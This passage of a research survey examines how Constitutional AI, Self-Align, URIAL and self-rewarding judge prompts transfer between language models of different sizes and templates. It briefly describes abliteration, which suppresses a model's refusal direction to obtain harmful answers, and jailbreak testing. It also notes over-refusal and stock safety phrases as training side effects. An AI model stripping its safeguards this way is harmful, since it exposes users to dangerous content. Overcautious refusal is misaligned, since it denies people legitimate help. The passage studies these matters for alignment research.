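These results suggest dividing a prompt into two parts before moving it to another model. The task part states what the model should do. In a critique prompt, it would include the principle, what counts as a fault and how specific the criticism should be. The interface part adapts the task to one model and to the program that reads the output. It includes the role labels and special tokens, the choice between system prompt and user turn, the requested layout, and instructions against habits such as opening with "sure, here is a revised response". A developer would keep the task part fixed and rewrite the interface part for the new model.

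In outline, the chess study's software keeps the chess instructions and examples separate from an adapter, a piece of code that adds the layout each model needs. Models that write text receive instructions to reply in JSON, while Jev, which writes no text, receives a list of options. Without this separation, Lesort and colleagues could not have taken a prompt from Jev and run it on the other models.

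The division is hard to maintain once an optimiser rewrites the prompt. One of the prompts for Flash Lite requires the response to contain only the move, with no reasoning or labels. This interface instruction is inside the task part, and it fits awkwardly with the adapter's request for JSON. It could also prevent a model that reasons in its visible reply from writing out reasoning it needs.

Few-shot examples are difficult to move for the same reason, because they convey both content and format. A worked critique shows the model what kind of harm to look for, as well as how to lay out the critique and where to end it. A developer could keep the content of each example and rebuild its layout, but the content may not suit the target model either. Hugging Face decided that it didn't suit Mistral 7B and wrote new examples. PromptBridge doesn't help with this because it adapts only instructions.

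Rebuilding the interface also won't fix every drop in performance. GPT-4.1 did worse with the prompt for reasoning about beliefs tuned on DeepSeek-V3 than with the starting prompt, and either the layout instructions or the advice could be the cause. An experimenter could find out by replacing only the layout instructions and measuring how much of the loss disappears. If most of it remains, the advice suits DeepSeek-V3 but not GPT-4.1.

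### How far this applies to self-alignment

None of these exchanges used a self-alignment prompt. The tasks were programming, planning, chess, logic and similar problems whose answers a program can check. Wang and colleagues mention changes in safety behaviour between models only as a subject for future work.

Their closest test to self-alignment used MapCoder, a system in which four prompts have a model recall similar problems, plan a solution, write the code and debug it. The debugging step resembles critique and revision. The source model, GPT-4o, scored 92.7% on HumanEval. When Llama-3.1-70B ran all four steps, it scored 87.6% with the original prompts and 87.8% with the adapted ones. Changing a single prompt for the same model and benchmark had changed the score by 11 points, so the longer pipeline seems to have removed most of the effect.

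This is only partly encouraging. MapCoder's debugging step receives sample inputs with the correct outputs, so it can catch errors that an unsuitable prompt caused earlier. A critique prompt has no such check, so if the model overlooks the harm, no later step is likely to catch it. Adapting a single prompt can also lower the score. When Llama took over only the planning step, the score was 87.2% with the adapted prompt and 92.1% with the original.

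A moved prompt can also shift the grader's probabilities in the grading step. Chlenski and colleagues measured such shifts on their inference task. Replacing the starting prompt with an optimised one made the models' confidence in their answers more alike overall, but one model's shifts on individual questions predicted another's very poorly, accounting for about 4% of the variation on average (a squared correlation of 0.044). A judge prompt that corrects a source model's doubtful verdicts may therefore change a different set of verdicts on the target model.

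The formula is also harder to apply to self-alignment, because A has to be a single score. On HumanEval, the share of working programs is an obvious choice. But a revision prompt has to reduce harm and keep the answer useful, and the best prompt for one goal may not be the best for the other. If a borrowed prompt made the target model refuse every difficult question, its transfer gap would be close to zero for harmlessness and very large for helpfulness, so a single gap could hide the failure.

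## Constitutional AI repeated on smaller open models

For self-alignment, the closest evidence to these prompt exchanges comes from teams that ran a published method on another model. Constitutional AI is a useful case because Anthropic released its prompts, and several teams have since tried them, or versions of them, on open models with seven to nine billion parameters. The original model had 52 billion.

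### The original prompts

Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles, each pairing a critique request with a revision request. In the paper's example, someone asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the helpful-only model recommends an app. The critique request tells the model to look for seven kinds of fault, from "harmful" to "illegal", and the revision request tells it to remove all content of those kinds.

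In the transcript, the conversation has the labels "Human:" and "Assistant:", and the added steps have the labels "Critique Request:", "Critique:", "Revision Request:" and "Revision:". A program then removes the critique and replaces the first answer after "Assistant:" with the revision. The result looks like any other exchange, so the program can repeat the procedure with another principle drawn at random. Bai and colleagues did this four times for each of 182,831 harmful questions. They trained a base model on all the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers so that it would stay useful.

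The labels alone did not stop the model from confusing critiques with revisions, so the team added few-shot examples. The paper does not give the error rate with or without them, so anyone who drops or replaces the examples cannot predict how much the error rate will change.

In the original Constitutional AI work, the 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its first answers. A poor critique from a small model therefore doesn't prove that the port has failed, though a critique that misses the harm altogether is a more serious failure.

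### Mistral 7B with new examples

Hugging Face had Mistral-7B-Instruct write the answers, critiques and revisions, then trained the Mistral 7B base model on the results. Hugging Face also replaced Anthropic's few-shot examples with its own. In one of them, a user wants ideas for pranks on a boss. The critique request is to identify harm in both the question and the answer, and the revision politely explains why such pranks can hurt people.

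Hugging Face found that Anthropic's principles, without examples, were not enough to suppress the unwanted opening phrases. It concluded that small models in particular need a good system prompt, few-shot examples or some cleaning of their output. Hugging Face did not use Anthropic's own examples, so its results do not show whether those would also have solved the problem.

A side experiment shows that a prompt's style can carry over into the data. The team changed two revision requests to ask for sarcasm or humour and wrote matching examples. Some of the resulting answers were in what Hugging Face calls a "Texas cowboy style", with openings such as "Whoa, there, partner!"

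In the second training stage, Hugging Face treated each revision as better than the first answer to the same question, without using a judge prompt to compare them. It trained on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Omitting the judge prompt leaves one fewer prompt that might not suit the new model. But it relies on every revision being an improvement, which is false whenever the model has written a critique instead of a revision.

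Adding a 15% share of the constitutional data to ordinary chat data did not reduce helpfulness. The score on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that a language model grades from 1 to 10, rose from about 6.25 to 6.38. Hugging Face suspects that the trained model inherited some of the skill of Mistral-7B-Instruct, which generated the data, in which case the constitution had little to do with the gain.

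The safety test had ten prompts. The constitutional model avoided undesirable content on all ten, and a comparison model without the constitutional data did so on five of the same prompts. Chance alone would make all five differences favor the same model in one of 16 comparisons. Even a perfect score on ten prompts is compatible with a true failure rate of about 25%. Adding a jailbreak (a prompt that tells the model it is free of all rules) lowered the scores to five and one. The test supports the view that the method had some effect on Mistral 7B, but it is far too small to compare this port with any other.

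### Llama 3-8B and the endless farewell

Zhang first taught the Llama 3-8B base model to follow instructions using the public Alpaca-GPT4 dataset. The model then answered harmful questions, criticised its answers under Anthropic's principles, and revised them. Zhang trained it on 10,000 of the revised answers. In the second stage, the model wrote two answers to each question and GPT-4o picked the less harmful one. DPO on 5,000 such pairs produced the final model.

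The share of harmful requests that succeeded on HEx-PHI, a safety test, fell from 71% to 42%, and the MT-Bench score fell from 6.05 to 5.46. Zhang attributes the lost helpfulness to refusals of toxic questions. However, the MT-Bench score hardly changed for the first turn (6.84 to 6.63) and fell much more for the second (5.28 to 4.28), which suggests another cause. Each training pair had a single question and a revised answer, so the model got no practice at a second turn. Anthropic and Hugging Face also included ordinary helpful answers in their training mixtures to protect helpfulness, but Zhang doesn't mention any. Either difference could lower the score at any model size.

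The final model also began to repeat itself. It would finish an answer, invite further questions, wish the user a great day with a smiley, and then repeat these closing lines over and over. Zhang attributed this to the revisions from the first stage, many of which contained repeated emojis. In Zhang's view, the small model overfitted to the repetition and extended it to whole sentences, whereas a larger model would have treated the emojis as noise.

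The chat template is another possible explanation. If the training data or the template handles the end-of-turn token incorrectly, the model has to keep writing after its last sentence, and another polite closing is a likely continuation. The same fault could have put the repeated emojis into the revisions, since the model wrote those too. This is a guess, but the probability of the end-of-turn token after the first farewell would be easy to check.

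In a later course project, Zhang, in *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, tested the emoji explanation. GPT-4o-mini removed loops, emojis and broken-off sentences from the revisions, and later from the answer pairs, under instructions to leave every refusal or agreement as it was. Zhang then trained Llama 3-8B again and followed the DPO margin:

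margin = β log [π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β log [π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)]

Here x is the question, y₁ the preferred answer and y₂ the rejected one. π is the probability the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is that probability before DPO began, and β is a constant. The margin grows as the model favours the preferred answer more than it did at the start. It rose from 0.020 to 0.377, and the share of pairs with a positive margin rose from 32% to 68%.

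Zhang interprets these curves as a sign that the run did not collapse. They are weak evidence for that, because the margin is measured on existing answers, and a model can assign sensible probabilities to those and still loop when it writes its own. Zhang notes that the curves match the healthy part of the earlier run, which ended in a model that looped. Zhang had not yet run the project's program for counting repeated endings, or the safety and helpfulness tests, on the new model. The second run also used nearly twice as many answer pairs, so cleaning was not the only change.

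### Four models with reworded prompts

*How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, by Menke and Tan, examines only the critique and revision steps, without training. The four models were Llama 3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and a version of Llama 3.1-8B that DeepSeek had trained to reason before answering. All four normally refuse many harmful requests, so Menke and Tan used abliteration, which suppresses the direction in a model's activations that produces refusals, to get harmful answers to critique.

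Menke and Tan also rewrote the prompts. Anthropic's prompts continue the original conversation, while theirs start a new one that quotes the question and the first answer. The critique request tells the model to recommend a refusal "if necessary", a phrase that kept it from flagging harmless answers in trials. The revision request asks for only the revised response, which should prevent the opening phrases that caused problems for Hugging Face. They settled on this wording through repeated testing but do not say which of the four models they tested it on, so the prompts may suit some of the models better than others.

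The conclusions changed between versions of the paper. The first version reported that most of the models more than halved their harmful answers, with the DeepSeek model ahead and only Qwen2.5 weak at the critique step. In the final version, the strong results come from the two Llama-based models, and Gemma-2 joins Qwen2.5 in often missing the harm. Some critiques suggested ways to improve the harmful answer. The final abstract says that the other architectures showed "less improvement in harm detection", while the abstract in the workshop listing says that they "struggled" with it. The first version suggests that the method works on most small models and that explicit reasoning helps. The final version supports the narrower claim that success varies by model family.

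Even the narrower claim rests on little data. The test had 90 prompts, 15 in each of six categories. The DeepSeek model's revisions contained no harmful content in several categories, but a model that fails on 18% of prompts would still pass all 15 one time in 20.

The paper attributes the differences to architecture, but abliteration affected the models unequally. On a test of everyday moral judgement, Qwen2.5 fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while Llama 3.1 fell only from 60.2% to 59.4%. Qwen2.5 may have missed the harm because abliteration had damaged the model. That does not explain Gemma-2, which still scored 71.8% after abliteration but did badly as a critic.

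Gemma-2 also has no system role. For the critique, the other three models had a system prompt that described them as ethical evaluators. When Menke and Tan put the same sentence at the start of the user's message for Gemma-2, both its first answers and its revisions became more harmful, though the paper does not say by how much. They left the sentence out, so the difference in templates meant that Gemma-2 received different instructions from the other models.

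Results from Qwen2.5 hint that prompt format matters. After abliteration, the model nearly always answered "no" when asked whether an action was wrong, yet it could still identify harmful situations in multiple-choice questions. It had evidently kept some ability to recognize harm that the open question did not elicit. Menke and Tan suggest that prompts designed for each architecture might close this gap. The obvious next experiment would be to re-tune the ported prompts for Qwen2.5.

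### What each port changed

| | Bai and colleagues | Hugging Face | Zhang | Menke and Tan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that writes the revisions | Anthropic's helpful model | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama 3-8B, tuned on Alpaca-GPT4 | Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 (Llama version), Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 |
| Parameters | 52 billion | 7 billion | 8 billion | 7 to 9 billion |
| Principles and requests | Original | Anthropic's | Anthropic's | Reworded |
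| Few-shot examples | Original | New | None described | None |
| Layout | Plain transcript | Mistral's chat template | User and assistant turns, template not named | Each model's default template |
| Training | Supervised, then reinforcement learning | Supervised, then DPO | Supervised, then DPO | None |
| Judge of answer pairs | A language model, usually a base model | None | GPT-4o | None |
| Ordinary helpful answers in training | Yes | Yes | None described | No training |

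Every column differs from the original in more than size. When Llama 3-8B starts to loop, the cause could be its size, the missing examples, the training mixture or the handling of its template, and the experiment has no second run that changes only one of these. The good results are just as hard to attribute. Some of the improvement may have come simply from asking for a safe answer, which nobody had done at first.

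In the table, Mistral 7B kept its helpfulness and Llama 3-8B lost it, although the two models are almost the same size and both went through DPO. Size therefore cannot explain this difference, though it could still explain why both fall short of a larger model. The most likely explanations are the helpful answers in the training mixture and the few-shot examples, either of which could have protected Mistral from the faults that Zhang describes.

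### Repetitions from 2026

Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026), in *Statutory AI*, came closer to copying the original method word for word. They ran Anthropic's critique and revision loop on three models without training them, keeping the original few-shot examples and adding only an instruction to reason in steps. They compared this with their own method, which replaces Anthropic's principles with relevant articles of the French penal code, uses no examples, and has one round of revision instead of four. The table shows the share of answers to 1,000 adversarial requests that GPT-5 judged harmful.

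| Model | First answer | After Constitutional AI | After the legal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |

Anthropic's examples evidently work well enough on Mistral 7B to remove most of the harm. Hugging Face may still have been right to replace them, because nobody in this experiment tried new examples on the same model.

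The last two columns use the same model and template but different prompts. The legal version reduced harm on every model, but by very different amounts. It removed about a quarter of the harm that remained after Constitutional AI on Mistral 7B, and about three-quarters on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format, because the legal version also changes the rules and forbids harmful content even in fiction. The absolute figures also depend on the judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 42.8% of Mistral's revised answers harmful, while GPT-5 rated 29.5% of the same answers harmful.

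*Beyond Preferences* (2026) rewrote the prompts more thoroughly to produce training data for a Mistral model. The critique must be JSON with a rationale and a list of required changes. The revision prompt includes this JSON and instructions to keep the answer short and not refer to the initial answer, which helps prevent misplaced comments that can spoil training data. The prompt for the initial answer includes a request for the "best safe answer", so the critique starts from a less harmful draft than in Anthropic's version.

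Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fully replicated Constitutional AI, including the training, on Olmo-3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter open model, in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*. They used it as a baseline for their own method, which trains a model to criticise and revise its answers under whatever principles the prompt contains. Claude Opus 4.8, acting as judge, chose the new method's answers over Constitutional AI's in 77% of comparisons on principles that were not used to train the new method.

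An indirect comparison suggests that Constitutional AI did help this small model. On financial questions, the new method beat the untrained Olmo in 70% of comparisons and the Olmo trained with Constitutional AI in 59%, with the principles in the system prompt both times. On medical questions, it beat them in 84% and 72%. The new method won less often against the constitutional model in both fields, which would be surprising if that model's training had ended in the kind of collapse that Zhang saw.

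### Does self-improvement emerge with scale?

Zhang concludes from the loops in Llama 3-8B that self-improvement is an emergent property, like reasoning and mathematical ability, meaning that small models lack it and it appears once models become large enough. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) cites Zhang's result to support the statement that the method's synthetic data can cause collapse in smaller models.

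Testing for emergence requires models of several sizes with the same prompts, template and training data, but Zhang trained only one size. The comparison with a larger model relies on Anthropic's paper, whose setup differs from Zhang's in nearly every row of the table. Anthropic's large models also had such habits. With too much reinforcement learning, they could answer most harmful prompts with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". This is milder than an endless farewell, but it is also a trained pattern that the model applies far too widely.

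Zhang's own figures also fit poorly with the claim. The attack success rate fell by 29 percentage points, so the 8-billion-parameter model became less harmful by training on its own revisions and on its own answers, with GPT-4o choosing between them. But it failed to write clean text. That failure could be either a limit of small models or a fault in this data that filtering would remove.

Results from models with more than 52 billion parameters don't fit a simple size threshold either. In *Self-Directed Synthetic Dialogues and Revisions Technical Report*, Lambert, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) wanted DBRX, Mistral Large and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to criticise and revise their own conversations. None of these open models produced stable critiques, so GPT-4 wrote them instead. Anthropic's smaller model had managed this step two years earlier, with few-shot examples and a format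 its developers had chosen for it.

In that project, Lambert and colleagues had to discard 4,112 samples from the Llama model because it had not followed the instructions or had departed from the chat template, for instance by switching from the label "AGENT:" to "assistant:". They discarded only three from DBRX. If the 23,262 published Llama samples are what remained, they discarded about 15% of that model's revisions, many of which may have been good.

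Comparisons within one model family are more informative, because the models differ in fewer other ways. *Reflect* (2026) tested a critique and revision procedure on three sizes of GPT-4.1, and the smallest gained the most. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that the critique step helped its smaller models more than its larger ones. A smaller model probably starts with worse answers and so has more to correct. Both results are some evidence that a small model can usefully revise its answers, though neither shows that it can safely train on those revisions.

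Bell and colleagues provide the best evidence on training. They first taught Tulu-3-8B the format of critique and revision with examples written largely by GPT-4.1. Its answers then beat those of the original model, which had the same principles in its system prompt, in 78% of comparisons. Further training by reinforcement learning raised this to 89% with the original Tulu as the judge, and to 95% with a stronger judge. An 8-billion-parameter model can therefore supply feedback that improves a model of its own size, though the improved model here was first trained on examples from a larger one.

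The same experiments show how easily a poor fit between prompt and model could be mistaken for an effect of model size. Using prompts alone, without training, each of the five models had to decide whether to keep or revise its first answer. They revised between 21% and 99% of the time. Training appeared to help Olmo with 32 billion parameters much more than Olmo with 7 billion, since the trained version beat the prompted one in 85% of comparisons for the larger model and 67% for the smaller. When Bell and colleagues counted only the cases in which both versions had revised, the figures were 59% and 55%, and neither was clearly above half. Much of the apparent effect of size thus seems to come from how often the prompted model revised, which a small change to the prompt might alter.

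Small models can also learn from revisions written by a much larger one. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral 7B on 1,000 examples, half of them safety answers that a 405-billion-parameter model had revised. The trained models did significantly better than the original on a general safety test, even when the safety examples covered only one kind of harm. Del Pinal and colleagues point out that this is not self-improvement, because a different model wrote the revisions. Their result makes it unlikely that a 7-billion-parameter model is too small to learn from this kind of data. It does not test Zhang's other suspicion, that such models write revisions too poor to learn from.

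The same principles can have opposite effects on models of similar size. In *MedConstBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical ethics dilemmas, one constitution raised MiMo-7B's scores on every principle but lowered Llama-3-8B's overall score from 1.57 to 1.25. That constitution worked best for eight of the ten models tested. Zhang also used Llama-3-8B, so some of the problems in that port may be specific to this model rather than common to small models.

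Larger models probably revise better overall. In Delage and colleagues' experiments, the two bigger or newer models left about half as much harm after revision as Mistral 7B did, although Mistral is also older and ran in a compressed version. If the improvement with size is gradual, small models would be less reliable, but there would be no size below which the method fails. Running Zhang's pipeline on Llama 3-70B with the same prompts, template and data mixture would show whether the farewells stop with a larger model.

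## Alignment prompts written for base models: Self-Align and URIAL

Unlike Constitutional AI, which starts from a model that already answers questions, Self-Align and URIAL, two methods from 2023, start from a base model, which has no chat template. Their prompts have to create the assistant by describing it, giving examples of its responses, and marking in ordinary text where each speaker begins and ends. Magpie's prompt, by contrast, consists only of a template.

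### How Self-Align produced Dromedary

In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) applied Self-Align to Meta's base model LLaMA-65b and called the result Dromedary. The whole process needed fewer than 300 lines of human writing: 195 seed prompts, 16 principles and five worked examples. The base model wrote 366,718 new questions and tasks from the seed prompts. About a quarter came from prompts about subjects where a model is likely to get the facts wrong, such as future events or the law.

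The prompt for answering them is a transcript about an assistant code-named Watson. It opens with the numbered principles, which include discouraging harmful activities and admitting a lack of knowledge. In the worked examples, a line labelled "Watson (internal thoughts)" between the user's message and the reply describes the question and lists the principles that apply. When the user asks who is US president in 2025, this line states that Watson's knowledge ends in 2021 and lists the principles on helpfulness, candour and dated knowledge. Watson then replies that it cannot predict the answer.

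Each example ends with the user writing "Good job! Clear context" and Watson replying with a scripted thank-you. These lines mark the end of a conversation in words, since a base model has no special token for the end of a turn.

LLaMA-65b answered the new questions by continuing this transcript. Sun and colleagues filtered out low-quality responses, which left 258,878 question-answer pairs, about 71% of the total. They deleted the principles, examples and internal thoughts. They then trained LLaMA-65b on the pairs in a short plain-text layout with one heading for the user and another for Dromedary, which in effect gave the base model its own chat template.

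The trained model's answers were often too brief, perhaps partly because the team had capped each answer at 256 tokens. They set this cap because the Watson prompt took up about 1,800 tokens of LLaMA's limited context. In a last stage, the team prompted the trained model to write longer answers and trained LLaMA-65b again on 358,777 of them.

On a multiple-choice test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, LLaMA-65b chose the better answer 77% of the time and Dromedary 83%. On the harmlessness questions, the figures were 71% and 91%. None of the five worked examples contains a harmful request, so the model apparently relied on the written principles and what it already knew to handle them.

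### Why Dromedary-2 is not a test of the model

*SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) applied a revised version of the method to LLaMA-2-70b to produce Dromedary-2, changing much more than the base model.

| | Dromedary | Dromedary-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | LLaMA-65b | LLaMA-2-70b |
| Principles in the answering prompt | 16 | 17 |
| Worked examples | 5 | 6 |
| Source of the questions | Written by the base model | About 150,000 from existing datasets, mostly ShareGPT (shared ChatGPT conversations) |
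| Separate stage for longer answers | Yes | No |
| Reinforcement learning | No | Yes, guided by 14 further principles |

The sixth example encourages answers that start with an overview, go into detail and end with a summary. With the new prompt, LLaMA-2 no longer needed the stage for longer answers. The new example, the newer model and its longer context could each explain this.

The paper isolates the effect of only one change, reinforcement learning, which raised the MT-Bench score from 6.91 to 7.37. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, it raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 75% to 84%. Even before reinforcement learning, the score was 14 points above the original Dromedary's 61%, and the changes to the base model, the prompt and the questions could each have contributed. The two base models had similar scores, 53% for LLaMA-65b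 and 50% for LLaMA-2-70b, so a more truthful base model is not an obvious explanation. But a base model's score does not measure how well it follows a long list of principles, and test conditions may have differed between the papers. Running the old prompt on LLaMA-2-70b with the same questions would show how much the new prompt contributed.

The team also wrote three of the new principles to correct problems it saw in one model's answers during reinforcement learning, such as self-praise. Another model might not have these problems, or might have others that the principles don't cover.

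### URIAL's prompt and its first results

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared the chat version of Llama-2-7b's answers, token by token, with what the base model would have written. At 77.7% of positions, the base model's most likely token matched the chat model's. The large differences were mostly in style, such as greetings, linking words and safety disclaimers. URIAL tries to supply that style through the prompt alone, without any training.

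The prompt is fixed and has about 1,000 tokens. Its preamble introduces a list of conversations, with the user's text under "# Query:" and the assistant's under "# Answer:". It then describes the assistant as helpful, respectful, honest, and free to decline some topics, in terms adapted from Llama-2-chat's system prompt. Three examples follow: a request for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, a role-play about a police interrogation, and a question about renewable energy. The answers open with a greeting and end on a friendly note, and two of them contain a numbered list. Triple backquotes enclose each piece of text.

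Lin and colleagues tested the prompt on three base models with 1,000 requests. GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, and the table gives the averages.

| Base model | No preamble or examples | URIAL, three examples | URIAL, eight examples | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.37 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7b | Not given | 4.63 | 4.62 | 4.44 |
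| Llama-2-70b (compressed) | 3.33 | 4.74 | Not given | 4.67 |

With the same prompt, two of the three base models scored higher than their instruction-tuned versions. The prompt transferred successfully without changes, which was easier because the models had no templates to convert between. A different set of three examples scored 4.64 on Mistral-7b, against 4.63 for the original set. Lin and colleagues conclude that URIAL is robust to the choice of examples, but their evidence here is one alternative set on one model.

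The preamble seems to matter for safety. Llama-2-70b had a safety score of 4.88 with the preamble and only the renewable energy example, compared with 1.50 with neither preamble nor examples. An answer about solar panels doesn't show how to handle harmful requests, so most of this gain probably came from the preamble's rules, as Dromedary's harmlessness seems to have come from its principles.

### URIAL on nine base models

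*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) compared URIAL with instruction tuning on nine base models, using MT-Bench. Some of the scores came from URIAL's own code repository. Each cell gives the score for the first turn, then the second.

| Base model | With URIAL | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.75 / 3.91 | 7.14 / 5.91 |
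| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 / 6.61 | 7.37 / 7.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 / 4.65 | 8.29 / 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 / 5.09 | 8.96 / 8.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 / 5.31 | 8.27 / 7.73 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 / 5.86 | 7.31 / 6.39 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 / 5.55 | 8.06 / 7.21 |
| Mixtral-8x22B (compressed) | 8.28 / 7.14 | 8.78 / 8.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 / 5.04 | 8.96 / 9.03 |

URIAL beat the instruction-tuned models only on the first turn, and only with Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, the two models on which it had also won in the original paper. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the examples may suit the models on which Lin and colleagues chose them, which would be prompt overfitting. Results for the two Mistral versions partly support this. From v0.1 to v0.2, URIAL's first-turn score fell by 0.50, while the instruction-tuned model's score rose by 0.75. A poorer fit between prompt and model could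 explain the fall, but more than half of the change in the gap between the two scores came from better instruction tuning.

URIAL is weaker on second turns because its three examples each contain a single question and answer, which gives the base model no pattern for a follow-up. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44.

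They also found that removing the preamble's rules made little difference to Mistral-7B-v0.2. This is consistent with the safety result for Llama-2-70b, because MT-Bench covers subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics, where a rule about harm rarely applies. The version of URIAL printed in their paper also has no safety rules, and its examples are about renewable energy, a maths problem and how to deep-fry a turkey, so the name URIAL refers to at least two different prompts.

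### Decoding settings and the choice of examples

URIAL uses greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, with a penalty on tokens that have already appeared. Lin and colleagues give the penalty as 1.1, but Zhao and colleagues found 1.15 in the published code. With the code's settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn without examples and 7.00 with URIAL. Without examples, the base model's score depended heavily on the temperature. With URIAL, answer quality was stable under most settings but fell at a temperature of 1 with every token allowed. The instruction-tuned version was stable under all the settings.

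Zhao and colleagues conclude that decoding settings were an overlooked reason for URIAL's success. The settings cannot be the only reason, because Lin and colleagues also used greedy decoding and a penalty when they tested Llama-2-7b without examples, and it still did far worse than with URIAL. Anyone who moves the prompt to another model needs to move the settings too. Someone who copied URIAL but sampled at a temperature of 1, as Constitutional AI does, could easily blame the prompt for poor answers caused by the sampling.

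Each answer in the examples has to stay matched to its question. Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.99 with the three examples intact, 6.94 with the answers alone, and 5.04 when each answer followed the wrong question. It scored 6.52 with no examples, so mismatched examples were worse than none. With six examples, the same mismatch cut Llama-3.1-8B's score from 7.81 to 2.13. A conversion program that shifts the examples by one turn could therefore do more damage than one that drops them.

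Zhao and colleagues then searched for extra examples that would raise Mistral-7B-v0.2's score and tried them, unchanged, on two other base models. The table shows first-turn scores.

| Prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2 (source) | Llama-2-7B-80k | Mixtral-8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL | 6.99 | 5.19 | 8.28 |
| One example added | 7.46 | 5.56 | 8.36 |
| Two added | 7.69 | 5.57 | 7.79 |
| Three added | 7.68 | 5.10 | 8.58 |

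Adding two examples raised the MT-Bench score by 0.70 points on Mistral and 0.38 on Llama, but lowered it by 0.49 on Mixtral. Adding a third helped Mixtral and hurt Llama. Part of the gain on Mistral is overfitting, since the search picked examples by their MT-Bench score, and some of the other changes are noise because the test has only 80 questions. Still, examples chosen on one base model clearly did not reliably help another. The experiment can't measure a transfer gap because it didn't include a search for the best examples on Llama or Mixtral.

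### Moving a transcript into a chat template

An instruction-tuned model already behaves much as URIAL's prompt is meant to make a base model behave. On Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, the full prompt lowered the first-turn score from 7.92 to 7.58 and the second-turn score from 7.18 to 6.48. The rules alone had little effect, so most of the drop came when the examples were added. Zhao and colleagues do not say how they fitted the prompt into Mistral's chat template.

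They also gave the model the example questions without the answers, and its first-turn score dropped to 4.29. It sometimes answered every question in the prompt, including the examples. The same change lowered the base model's score much less, from 6.52 to 5.90. A base model continues the text after the last question, but an instruction-tuned model may treat each question as a request. By analogy, a model that receives worked critiques inside a user message might criticise the example answers along with the real one.

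There are two obvious ways to convert such a transcript. The table works out their consequences from how templates operate, not from measurements.

| Part of the old prompt | One long user message | Separate turns |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | Stays where it was | Goes into the system prompt, or the first user turn if there is no system role |
| Worked examples | Look like a document the user has pasted | Look like replies the model has already given |
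| Labels such as "# Answer:" | Remain, but the template's own markers now separate the last one from the reply | Become redundant, and the preamble's description of them becomes wrong |
| Internal thoughts | Keep their label | Have no role of their own, so they share a turn with the answer |

Separate turns seem better, because they present the examples in the form the model saw in training. There is some support for this in the maths tests described earlier, where Qwen3-32B did well when it received a worked example as an earlier exchange between user and assistant. But those tests didn't include a version with the same example inside a single long message.

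Base and instruction-tuned models need different stopping rules. After a base model finishes an answer, it is likely to write another "# Query:" and a new question, so the program has to cut the text there or at the closing backquotes. An instruction-tuned model in its own template ends with an end-of-turn token instead and may never write the old markers. A program that requires those markers would reject good answers, and one that still stops at triple backquotes would cut many answers short at their first code block, because Markdown marks code blocks the same way.

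Self-Align's prompt is harder to convert because parts of its content are tied to the model it was written for. "Clear context" was a divider in the transcript, but a chat model that receives it as a user turn could take it as an instruction to forget what came before, including the principles. A model that reasons in a separate channel might put its internal thoughts there and leave out the labelled line that the extraction program needs. The principles and examples also give the model the name Watson and a knowledge cutoff of 2021. The revised prompt for Dromedary-2 replaced the name and changed the training date to September 2022. Copying the prompt verbatim to a current model would keep the old facts, and training on the resulting answers would teach the model that its knowledge ends years earlier than it does.

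## How the wording of judge prompts changes AI feedback

Self-Align and URIAL depend on prompts for writing answers. Other self-alignment methods also have a model grade its answers and train on the grades, so the wording of the judge prompt can change the training data.

### The five-point prompt in Self-Rewarding Language Models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B in repeated rounds on answers it had written and graded itself. Under their judge prompt, an answer earns one point for being relevant, a second for covering a substantial part of the question, a third for usefully addressing its basic elements, a fourth for being well organised and clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective, and a fifth for being "impeccably tailored" to the question. The model then justifies its grade in up to 100 words and ends with "Score:" and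 the total.

An answer that reads like a blog post can earn the third point but not the fourth, so the prompt rewards a particular voice as well as quality. None of the five criteria covers harm or factual accuracy. The prompt also includes an instruction to use "web search knowledge", although Llama 2 could not search the web. Yuan and colleagues note that the phrase came from an earlier prompt they had adapted.

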